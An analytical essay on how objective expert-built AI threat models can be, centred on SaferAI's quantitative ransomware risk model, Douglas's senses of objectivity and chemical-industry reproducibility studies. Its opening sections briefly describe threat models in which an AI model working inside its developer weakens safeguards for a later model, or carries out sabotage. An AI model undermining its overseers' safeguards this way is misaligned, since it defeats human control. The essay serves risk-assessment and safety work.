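# What Kind of Objectivity Can Expert-Built AI Threat Models Claim?

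## What is an AI threat model, and what would make one objective?

An AI threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and against which target. Security engineers have long made similar models for ordinary software. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments now use AI threat models to choose which dangers to test for, which safeguards to build and how much risk to accept. Some of these models include probabilities and damage figures. Because the worst of these harms have never happened, the figures rest largely on expert judgement, and anyone who has to act on them will want to know in what sense they are objective.

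*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, models a moderately skilled group that enters a small firm's network through a flaw in a public-facing application. The group steals and encrypts the firm's data, then demands money both for the key and for keeping the data private. In a biological scenario from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a novice with basic scientific training gets help from AI to make a known agent from published protocols and releases it among civilians. In a loss-of-control threat model, the AI system is itself the actor. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, describes how an AI model working inside Google DeepMind could weaken the company's safeguards, leaving a gap for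 a later model to exploit.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm, but developers use the term more widely. The first threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is sabotage, which Anthropic (2025) defined as autonomous action by its models that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The wider usage covers all three examples with one vocabulary.

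A threat model becomes a *risk model* when its steps carry quantities, so that someone can calculate a likelihood or an expected harm. The number or range that comes out, or that an expert gives directly, is a *risk estimate*. In a companion paper to the cyber study, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiply three things: how often someone sets the chain of events going, how probable it is that the chain runs to its end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate attacks they split the first factor in two, which gives

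expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. This is the *baseline* if it describes a world with little or no use of AI. If AI raises the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $24 million. The *uplift*, the part due to AI, is $14 million. As Murray and Barrett's group acknowledge, loss of control fits this scheme badly because without AI there is no such risk to serve as a baseline.

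A score on a capability test is not a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, which enter a risk model as inputs. Skill at hacking puzzles, for example, does no damage until someone, or the AI system itself, uses it against a target. To estimate damage from test scores, modellers mostly use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts where data are scarce. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, regard it as partly a stopgap, used because existing evaluations do not measure what a risk model needs.

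### Five kinds of claim

A threat model can make five kinds of claim, and a good argument for one may do nothing for the next.

1. A *possibility claim*: a pathway to harm is possible.
2. An *adequacy claim*: the list of pathways is good enough for the decision at hand.
3. A *bottleneck claim*: one pathway, or one step in a pathway, matters more than another.
4. A *step-probability claim*: a given step has a given probability.
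5. A *total-risk claim*: the whole has a given probability or expected harm.

The possibility claim is the most modest, but it requires more than it seems to. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that access to ESM3, an AI model for biology, could make four of them easier. It openly calls this judgement subjective. Even if the judgement is right about all four, the attack is possible only for an actor who can also manage the other three. One developer acknowledges a similar gap in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The developer's threat scenarios cover "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", and if a model turns out to enable that part, the developer promises to do more threat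 modelling to find out whether other barriers remain.

Adequacy is harder to establish, because it concerns what is missing. Murray and Barrett's group combine kinds of actor, target and attack into 560 possible cyber scenarios, of which the cyber study models nine. The researchers favoured attacks with a historical record, removed unrealistic and duplicate combinations, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a non-negligible difference. These are sensible ways to save labour, but the last one limits what the results can show. The models indicated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but because the researchers had selected for expected uplift, that proportion is no guide to the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They add that a partial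 set tends to yield a lower bound on the risk, which is of little use to someone who wants assurance that a system is safe.

An argument for safety depends especially on adequacy. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic examined eight pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Reassuring findings on all eight support an overall conclusion of safety only if there is no other dangerous pathway. The Google DeepMind reviewers raised the same kind of problem. Under the company's threat model, severe harm requires an AI system with both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth. The reviewers developed their own pathways, including one in which severe harm results from plain unreliability, which requires neither.

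Bottleneck claims are comparative, so they can hold even when the absolute estimates are wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank three countermeasures in the same order. If experts exaggerate the effect of AI threefold at every step, the ranking of the steps stays the same, but it can change if their errors are larger at some steps than at others. The cyber study suggests that AI helps attackers most with three of the fourteen tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods: getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. But the researchers tied their estimates to two benchmarks of technical hacking tasks and had none for social engineering, the trickery by which many attackers get in, so an error in estimating AI's effect there could change the order.

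If a model gives step probabilities and totals, their sizes must be right as well as their order. Multiplying the steps compounds small errors. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole has about an 11% chance; at 90% per step, it has 35%. An expert who is off by ten points at each step is therefore off by a factor of about three in the total. Multiplying separate estimates also assumes that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. A total meant to cover a whole domain, such as cybercrime, is also subject to every doubt about adequacy.

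### Douglas's eight senses of objectivity

Murray and his SaferAI colleagues make a claim about total risk, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish the numbers so that other experts can find precisely where they disagree.

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, starts from that sort of reliance. She argues that anyone who calls a result objective is calling on others to trust it: "I endorse this and you should too." She accepts only grounds for that trust that people can check in practice. She therefore sets aside the notion of knowledge independent of every human knower, because nobody can tell which claims would qualify. The remaining grounds fall into three groups: people's contact with the world, an individual's reasoning, and the social process that led to the result.

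Two senses of objectivity come from contact with the world. A result has *manipulable* objectivity when people can use it as a tool and it works reliably. Douglas borrows the example of electrons, which scientists do not doubt exist because they use them in microscopes to make images of other things. A result has *convergent* objectivity when several independent ways of investigating a question give the same answer, as when a birdwatcher recognises a species by both its colouring and its song.

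Douglas identifies three kinds of objectivity in individual reasoning, all concerning the role of values. *Detached* objectivity means not letting wishes take the place of evidence. *Value-free* objectivity means keeping all values out of the reasoning, including views about which mistakes would be worse. Douglas thinks this ideal is mistaken and would drop it. *Value-neutral* objectivity means taking a balanced position across the range of values that reasonable people hold, as a good literature review does. She does not recommend it in every case, for instance when one end of the range is racist and a middle position would be a bad one.

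The last three senses are social. *Procedural* objectivity requires that a procedure give the same outcome whoever carries it out, as in the marking of a multiple-choice test. *Concordant* objectivity requires that competent people agree without discussion. *Interactive* objectivity requires that a varied group has debated the outcome and that the group's criticism could have changed it.

Each sense is a matter of degree, and Douglas holds that none reduces to another. She argues, for example, that a rigid procedure removes the judgement of the person who applies it but keeps the values of whoever wrote the rules. Detachment does not guarantee convergence either, since a scrupulous researcher may still trust a faulty instrument. Douglas counts 42 possible reductions between the three groups and argues against only the most plausible, so she has not proved that all of them fail. Her arguments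 are still enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who infers one kind of objectivity from another, such as a developer who offers a careful procedure as evidence that independent methods would agree.

### What an outsider can check

Someone outside the team that built a threat model can use only some of the eight senses of objectivity. Manipulable objectivity would mean repeatedly changing a safeguard at the supposed bottleneck and seeing attacks fall as predicted. Defenders might manage something like this for common ransomware, but nobody can do it for an engineered pandemic. The three senses that concern individual reasoning are difficult to apply for another reason. An outsider can read the reasons an expert wrote down and ask whether a document treats rival values fairly, but has little way of knowing whether those reasons are what persuaded the expert.

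Procedural, interactive and convergent objectivity leave evidence that others can inspect. A second team can test procedural objectivity by working from the same instructions and materials and comparing its results with the first team's. This test requires published instructions, and rules strict enough that both teams would choose the same scenarios from the same 560. Matching results would still not show whether the rules themselves are sound. The cyber study, for example, counts all harm in dollars, although its authors recognise that attacks on infrastructure can kill. A second team that followed this rule would confirm the total but would also leave out deaths, except to the extent that they had a dollar value.

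The evidence for interactive objectivity is a record of who objected, what they said and what changed as a result. Anthropic provides part of such a record when it reports that work with two review teams, an internal one and METR, led it to revise its threat models substantially. How much weight such criticism deserves depends on conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino set out, such as whether the group really responds to it. Interactive objectivity matters most for the adequacy claim, because a critic with a different background may notice pathways that the procedure for listing them overlooks.

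Convergence requires more than one line of evidence. For example, an outsider can compare an estimate built up from the steps of an attack with a count of past incidents and see where they agree. If the experts who estimated the steps had already seen the incident count, agreement shows little. Douglas cites Peter Kosso's work on when lines of evidence are independent. Claims about bottlenecks seem well suited to this test, because models with different structures can agree on a ranking even if they don't agree on any of the numbers.

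Concordant objectivity can also be inspected, and it is the easiest kind to measure because a questionnaire is enough. But the result supports little. If twenty specialists in a poll each put the chance of some step at about 30%, none of them has had to answer an objection, so their agreement is not interactive. A specialist who knows of a defence that makes the step much harder has no occasion to tell the other nineteen. The agreement is not convergent either, because convergence depends on the number of separate routes to the evidence rather than the number of people. Twenty specialists who have all read the same threat report supply one line of evidence. A single researcher with two independent methods can do better, and Douglas notes that convergent objectivity does not require a group. She allows that unprompted agreement among competent people counts for something, and for more when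 the people are diverse. Such agreement screens out individual quirks, but it does not protect against an illusion or a value that the whole group shares.

The distinction affects how one reads a *Delphi study*, in which experts estimate, see one another's answers and reasons, and estimate again. The cyber study used a version of this method with nine experts for one of its scenarios. The spread of answers measures concordance in the first round, which works as a poll, but not after the discussion, when the experts have heard each other. If the second-round answers are closer together, argument may have corrected someone, or the less confident experts may have given way to the more confident, and one can tell which happened only from the reasons they gave. Neither is convergence in Douglas's sense, because the discussion gives the experts no new route to the evidence.

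### Doubts about the word

Some philosophers would rather avoid the term. Ian Hacking (2015), in *Let's Not Talk About Objectivity*, denies that objectivity is a virtue and calls it "the proclaimed absence of this or that vice". He argues that what matters in any real dispute is the particular way someone has failed to be objective, and he urges philosophers to work on cases instead of generalities. He also counted "objective" among what he called elevator words, which raise the tone of a discussion without adding to it. Inkeri Koskinen's survey of the debate, *Values and Objectivity*, repeats his example that adding "it is true that" to the remark that a cat is on a mat tells the listener nothing more about the cat. A company that calls its risk estimate "objective" may likewise be adding nothing to it, and perhaps hoping to shield it from criticism.

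Koskinen (2018), in *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, would keep the word "objective" but define it more precisely. On her account, calling something objective means that others can rely on it because someone has averted important risks of error that arise from our imperfections as knowers, such as wishful thinking or a bias that a whole field shares. She speaks of reliance rather than trust, which is Douglas's term, because a method that disappoints us has not betrayed us. Douglas's senses of objectivity then name such risks or ways of reducing them. Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, goes further towards a unified account, arguing that objectivity has one core meaning and that its supposed senses are criteria for it or means of achieving it.

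This last disagreement matters little to someone examining a threat model, because the second team, the record of objections and the independent method are worth having whether they are senses of objectivity or means to it. Hacking's advice matters more, because it replaces "is this threat model objective?" with questions that can be answered, such as whether the developer chose the pathways that its product was likely to pass, or whether anyone had the standing to object.

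The first consequence of Koskinen's account is that a safeguard works only against the failing it was built for. Koskinen (2020) observes in *Objectivity in contexts* that procedural objectivity guards against the quirks of individual researchers but not against a bias that the whole community shares. Shared bias is a concern in AI risk modelling because few people know both AI and the relevant field of harm. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote all four of the risk modelling papers that supply most of the definitions above. Nothing suggests that they are biased, but agreement among those papers is weak evidence that they are not.

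The second consequence is that some errors have nothing to do with objectivity. Koskinen describes a researcher who overlooks relevant data, then promptly takes it into account on learning of it. This researcher was ignorant, and it would be odd to say that they lacked objectivity. Much of what could be wrong with an AI threat model is of this kind, because the attack may have no precedent, the defences may be secret, or the AI system may have capabilities no one has tested. Better procedures and livelier criticism can expose these gaps and sometimes prompt someone to collect the missing data. Until someone does, a step probability can be as objective as experts are able to make it and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

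## How do experts turn a threat model into numbers?

SaferAI's cyber study lets readers trace a step probability back to its origins. Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios, split each attack into stages, and estimated the risk without AI. They then picked benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what an AI model can do, asked experts what each level of ability would change, and combined the answers by simulation. This section follows their model of ransomware attacks on small firms because it is the only one of their nine models for which human experts estimated AI's effect. For the other eight, the team used AI models prompted to answer as experts.

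### Scenarios and stages

Each of the nine scenarios combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method. The team classified attackers using the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The scenarios range from a lone amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state cyber unit stealing missile and aircraft designs. Ransomware and sabotage of the electricity grid each appear twice, once against a smaller target and once against a larger one, so that the team could see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

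The attacker in the ransomware model is a criminal group of about ten people with resources of about $1 million, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The team went through the fourteen ATT&CK tactics and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. It kept lateral movement, in which intruders spread from the first machine to others, because a group stuck on one machine has little to hold to ransom. It dropped persistence, the measures that preserve access over a long period, because a fast group may not need it. The team also dropped defence evasion, because the other steps already reflect its effects. The model treats each remaining step as either a complete success or a failure.

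How finely to split an attack is a judgement, and both narrow and broad steps have drawbacks. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues explain that a narrow step is easier to estimate and to match with a test. A broad step, though, lets experts draw on what they know about outcomes without spelling out every route. If the steps are narrow, two experts may picture different routes, and multiplying the estimates can then give a probability for an attack that nobody had in mind.

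### The baseline

The team next estimated each quantity for a world in which AI makes no real difference. They had to derive most of these figures, including the number of criminal groups. LockBit, a business that supplied ransomware to criminal customers called affiliates, had 193 affiliates at its height. Using that as a guide, the team assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest such businesses and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all. They assumed that a third of these were groups of the right size, and rounded the result to 200. They then estimated that 40% of those groups attacked firms of the right size, that 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Sources conflicted on how many groups both encrypt and steal data, and the team chose 40% as the most directly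 usable figure.

The team estimated the number of attacks each group attempts in a year in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The 150 comes from the working capacity of ten people. This was initially six attacks a week, which the team thought too many for such a group to manage, so they halved it. The 350 comes from the number of successful attacks per criminal, and the 400 from the number of ransoms a group might need to stay motivated. Both depend on the same assumed success rate of about 10% per attack, so they do little to confirm each other. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to working capacity.

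Each baseline model had one expert reviewer. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. That is a good sign, but the test involved only one person and three false numbers. The team also concedes that reviewers who start from a finished model may stay too close to its figures.

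### From test scores to crime

Nobody has data on how much more damage criminals do for each extra point an AI model scores on a test. The team therefore needed tests that experts could reason from. They looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two that were realistic, well regarded and still far from solved. Cybench consists of puzzles like those in hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

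The method requires tasks ranked by difficulty. For Cybench, the researchers ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench had no reliable ranking, so they made one with the help of an AI model and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of it.

Real AI systems, however, do not solve tasks in order. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. To place the system on their scale, the team added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks upward from the easiest task until the next one would have exceeded that total. They stopped at task 14, where the sum was 105. In the model, the system therefore counts as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

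These scores date from October 2025. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested it on, compared with about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year. The best public models in December 2026 can often do a full day's skilled programming on their own, and many tests that were hard in 2025 are no longer hard for them. The team also made estimates for an imagined AI that solves even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Those estimates are now probably a better guide than the ones labelled "state of the art".

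For each estimate, an expert had to imagine an AI model that reliably solves a given task and every easier one, but mostly fails at harder ones. "Reliably" meant more than nine times in ten. The criminals have full use of this AI. How many groups would now attack, for example, or how likely would they be to get in? The answer had four parts:

- a best guess
- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
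- the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two.

An expert might answer that the chance of getting in is 70%, that it could be as low as 55% or as high as 85%, and that they are 80% sure of that range. The format comes from the IDEA elicitation protocol, which has experts choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it, because this tends to reduce overconfidence.

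### What the nine experts said

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities in the ransomware model at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They then had to do it again after a group discussion led by superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. To keep the work manageable, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

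The experts had to infer real-world numbers from the puzzles an AI could solve, and some inferences were more direct than others. The chance of getting into a network was easier to estimate because some of the harder tasks involve exploiting the same kind of flaw that lets intruders in. The experts thought an AI that could do those tasks might make success almost certain. The number of criminal groups was harder to infer. Some experts argued that newcomers are held back by the need for a ransomware business to accept them, rather than by a lack of technical skill, and noted that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without a supplier by using old, publicly available ransomware code. The chance that a victim pays was among the most disputed probabilities, because the experts did not know whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good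 at negotiating.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their answers also spread further apart as the AI grew more capable, but only on quantities. The team points out that the scale may account for much of this difference, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 80% of the time without AI, an expert can claim that AI raises that by a quarter at most, but can multiply the number of attackers by ten. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore may not mean that experts know more about them.

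The team also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when their answers were unusual. For each expert, they correlated the width of the ranges with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges grew steadily wider as the guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no such relation. The nine experts' correlations were between 0.08 (almost no relation) and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

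The result shows that a narrow range meant different things for different experts. It does not measure *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An expert with good private reasons for an unusual view could score low and still be right, and all nine experts could be far from the truth.

Some answers were also odd. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. Another gave the same number at all five levels of AI ability. The panel has nine members who count equally, so one such slip affects a ninth of the input to the final estimate.

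### Combining the answers

An attack succeeds only if every step does. To get the overall probability, the team multiplies the steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones have worked:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

In the ransomware model's baseline, the group's chances are 60% for getting in, 50% for running its code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for doing the final damage. Multiplying these five probabilities gives about 11%.

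The condition matters because it removes the need to assume that the steps are independent. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But most groups that pass the first step are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second, and the true chance of passing both is 41%. An expert who forgets the condition and answers 50% for the second step will make the attack look much less likely than it is. The team also simplified the question by asking experts to condition only on the previous step. This loses no accuracy if the earlier steps give no further information about the next one. They do give more information when groups differ in skill, because success at two steps is stronger evidence of skill than success at one.

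The team turned each four-part answer into a probability distribution so that the total would reflect the experts' uncertainty. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. With a most likely value *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If the most likely number of groups were 10 and the limits were 1 and 40, the mean would be 13.5. The mean is higher than the best guess because the maximum is much further from that guess than the minimum is, and a different family of distributions would change the size of this gap.

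A computer then picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Because each run uses only one expert, a consistently pessimistic expert's answers are combined with each other rather than with other experts' answers. In the human panel's results, a minority of very high outcomes pulled the average, or expected harm, above the entire middle half of the simulated outcomes. The simulation can reflect only the uncertainty that the experts reported, not doubt about whether the team chose the right steps.

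### How errors multiply

The earlier invented example, with 100 groups, 10 attempts each and $200,000 per success, also shows how sensitive the total is. Suppose that its 5% success rate comes from three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25:

100 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $200,000 = $10 million a year.

If all six inputs are too low by a factor of two, the true figure is 2⁶, or 64, times as high, which makes $640 million. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error in the total is then a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5, because the exponent grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The true figure would then be roughly $2 million to $55 million.

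The ransomware model probably falls between these cases. Its nine experts estimate ten quantities from the same two benchmarks, and each time they have to infer skill at crime from skill at test tasks. If they overrate what success on a test task implies, they are likely to do so in many of the estimates, and adding more experts like them would not correct the error.

Some comparisons are more reliable than the estimates themselves, because dividing the AI-assisted estimate by the baseline cancels any error that affects both by the same factor. Murray and colleagues therefore consider their results useful for setting priorities and judging the direction of change, but not for decisions that depend on the exact numbers.

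### A network of causes

SaferAI's ransomware model has only one path to a successful attack and no defender who reacts to AI. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a wider structure that includes defences. They use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, but a simple one.

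Jackson's group sketch a network for phishing in which the AI's command of language and the firm's email filter both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. They do not give a full set of probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that AI makes 70% of the emails convincing. The filter stops half of the convincing emails and 80% of the clumsy ones. Employees open 30% of the convincing emails that reach them and 10% of the clumsy ones. They therefore open about 11% of all the emails sent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1). A better filter that stopped 80% of both kinds would reduce this to about 5%. The network can also be used to reason backwards from an opened email, which, with the original filter, is 95% likely to have been convincing. SaferAI's simpler network gives the overall chance of success but cannot answer every question of this sort.

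A network can also take in more kinds of evidence. Jackson's group cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in phishing messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. A trial like that measures how people respond, which hacking puzzles can't do. Where data are thin, the group would treat an expert's opinion as a small set of observations, using more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the chance of success at 30% and the modellers count this as 20 observations, 6 of them successes. If 15 of 30 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. But if experts differ in how they set their ranges as much as the nine on SaferAI's panel did, weighting them by confidence may give overconfident experts too much weight.

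The proposal remains a sketch. Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities, a gap that SaferAI filled with expert judgement. Someone also has to fill in large tables, since a variable with five direct causes, each with three possible states, needs 243 rows. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network cannot contain loops. It therefore cannot directly show attackers adapting to a filter while defenders adapt the filter in response.

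### Threat models without numbers

Most AI developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks instead of calculating risk. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in the 2025 versions of these frameworks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" and to additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks. They object that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed size, and that most of the frameworks compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without it. Under that comparison, small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases without any single release looking serious.

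Meta's framework was closest to a full threat model. One of its scenarios is an automated attack on a well-protected company, for instance to hold it to ransom, with much the same stages as SaferAI's: breaking in, gaining privileges, moving through the network, finding sensitive data and taking it out. Meta treated the ability to solve complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional as the sign of this danger. SaferAI started from similar evidence and arrived at a similar attack, but it asked each expert for 50 estimates along the way. Meta's framework goes directly from that ability to the attack, so a critic has no intermediate figure to dispute.

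A few developers did include numbers. Magic, a smaller company, based its threshold partly on a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework mentioned a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson's group could not establish why. Such numbers make a threshold clearer, but someone still has to estimate whether a model has reached it.

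A verbal threshold has advantages too. A company can adopt one before any data exist, and nobody will mistake it for a measurement. This may partly explain why such thresholds last. Jackson and colleagues still found, in their paper on open problems later in 2026, that developers' thresholds were largely qualitative or based on capabilities alone.

### Where judgement entered

With a verbal threshold, most of the judgement is in deciding whether an AI model's help to attackers counts as "significant". SaferAI's ransomware model spreads the judgement over many smaller decisions. The nine panel members made only one group of these, the uplift estimates, so a larger or better panel would improve those estimates but not the other decisions.

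| Stage | What someone had to judge | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which nine of 560 combinations to model | SaferAI's team, with four cybersecurity experts |
| Unit of harm | Whether dollars can stand for every kind of damage | The team |
| Steps | Which tactics are essential, how finely to split them, and whether to ignore partial success | The team |
| Baseline | The shares that reduce 700 affiliates to 10 groups, and the choice of 200 attempts a year | The team, with one expert reviewer |
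| Attackers' access to AI | Whether criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards | The team, which assumed that they can |
| Defences | Whether defenders will respond to AI | The team, which left any response out |
| Benchmarks | Which two to use, and which steps each one bears on | The team |
| Difficulty | The order of the BountyBench tasks | An AI model, with a partial check by an expert |
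| State of the art | Which task on the scale matches a real AI system's scores | The team |
| Panel | Whom to invite | The team, though 34 of the 43 did not take part |
| Uplift | 50 best guesses per round, each with a range and a level of confidence | Each of the nine experts |
| Combination | The shape of the curves, and equal weight for every expert | The team |
| Use | Whether the result is good enough to act on | The team, and then each reader |

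## Would another team following the same procedure reach the same result?

A second team that followed SaferAI's published method would still have to choose its own steps, baseline figures and panel, and it might reach a very different total. Readers would then have no obvious reason to prefer one total to the other. If the method were procedurally objective, the totals would not differ so much. Reading even a detailed method can't establish that it is procedurally objective, but other fields have tested for this by giving several teams the same job.

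### Why strangers accept numbers made by rules

The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why institutions want results that do not depend on who produced them. In 1853, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace experienced judgement about whether an insurance company was sound. They had enough standing to resist demands for uniform rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, had less freedom. From 1936 the law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, and railways, power companies and rival agencies all had reasons to attack the Corps's calculations. The Corps responded by making its rules for those calculations increasingly detailed. On Porter's account, strict quantification spreads where outsiders distrust the experts and are strong enough to challenge them, because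 rules let outsiders accept a number without trusting the person who calculated it.

The rules still contain value judgments. Suppose a dam will prevent $1 million of damage fifty years from now. If the rulebook discounts future benefits at 3% a year, preventing that damage is worth about $228,000 today, and at 6% it is worth about $54,000. Every engineer who follows the rulebook will get the same answer, but whoever set the rate has already decided how much future benefits count.

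AI developers are in a position more like the Corps's than the actuaries'. They assess the risks of products they want to sell, and outsiders have good reason to ask for more than the company's word. Porter's history suggests that rule-based numbers would help satisfy those outsiders, but it gives no reason to think the numbers would be more accurate than an honest expert's judgement.

### What elicitation protocols settle

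In expert elicitation, a protocol sets the procedure. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without letting its loudest members dominate. In its classic form, the experts stay anonymous to one another. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), whose question format SaferAI borrowed, experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make second private estimates, which the organisers average. The experts don't have to agree. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements, but a facilitator then leads the group to a single probability distribution. This distribution is supposed to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

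These protocols standardise how experts give their answers. For example, they can stop an organiser from letting the most senior person speak first or from accepting a best guess without a range. But organisers still decide whom to invite, what background material to provide, how to word the questions and which steps of the attack to ask about, so two organisers could both follow IDEA perfectly and ask about different attacks.

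The method of combining answers also matters. If three experts put the chance of some step at 1%, 10% and 50%, their average is about 20% and their median is 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives a probability of about 9%. Other organisers would give more weight to experts who had done well on test questions. A SHELF group might settle on any of these figures or another, depending on whose argument the others found convincing.

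Even with identical questions and rules, the result depends partly on which experts are chosen. If experts' guesses about one quantity typically differ from the profession's median by a factor of three, and organisers take the geometric mean of nine guesses, two panels drawn at random from the same profession will typically differ by a factor of about 1.7. If a risk model multiplies four such quantities, the results will typically differ by a factor of about 2.8 if the errors are independent, or about 8 if the experts who guess high on one quantity guess high on all of them. A larger panel would reduce this difference, but SaferAI approached 43 people to get nine.

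### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best available test of whether risk analysts can reproduce one another's results comes from the chemical industry. European law requires plants that handle dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis, which is of limited use if its results depend on who does it. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes a first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, in which eleven teams produced very different results and the organisers could not find out in enough detail why. A project of the same name ran from 1998 to 2001 and set out to trace such differences to their causes.

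*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of the ASSURANCE project. Seven professional teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, analysed the same ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and questioned its staff, but each used its own methods and data. ASSURANCE therefore tested what competent analysts do when they study the same site and choose their own methods, rather than testing a single written procedure. AI developers are in roughly the same situation today.

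In the first stage, the teams used different techniques to look for possible accidents. Their lists differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. This gives some support to claims that a list of pathways is adequate, but an ammonia store is an easy case. It holds one dangerous substance in familiar equipment, and ammonia does not search for ways to escape, as an AI system might.

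All the teams then assessed eleven agreed accidents. Six teams estimated how often each would happen, and their estimates differed widely. For a break in the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the highest estimate was about 25,000 times the lowest. The organisers found that many of the teams' assumptions had little to do with how often equipment fails. For one ten-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was in use all year round.

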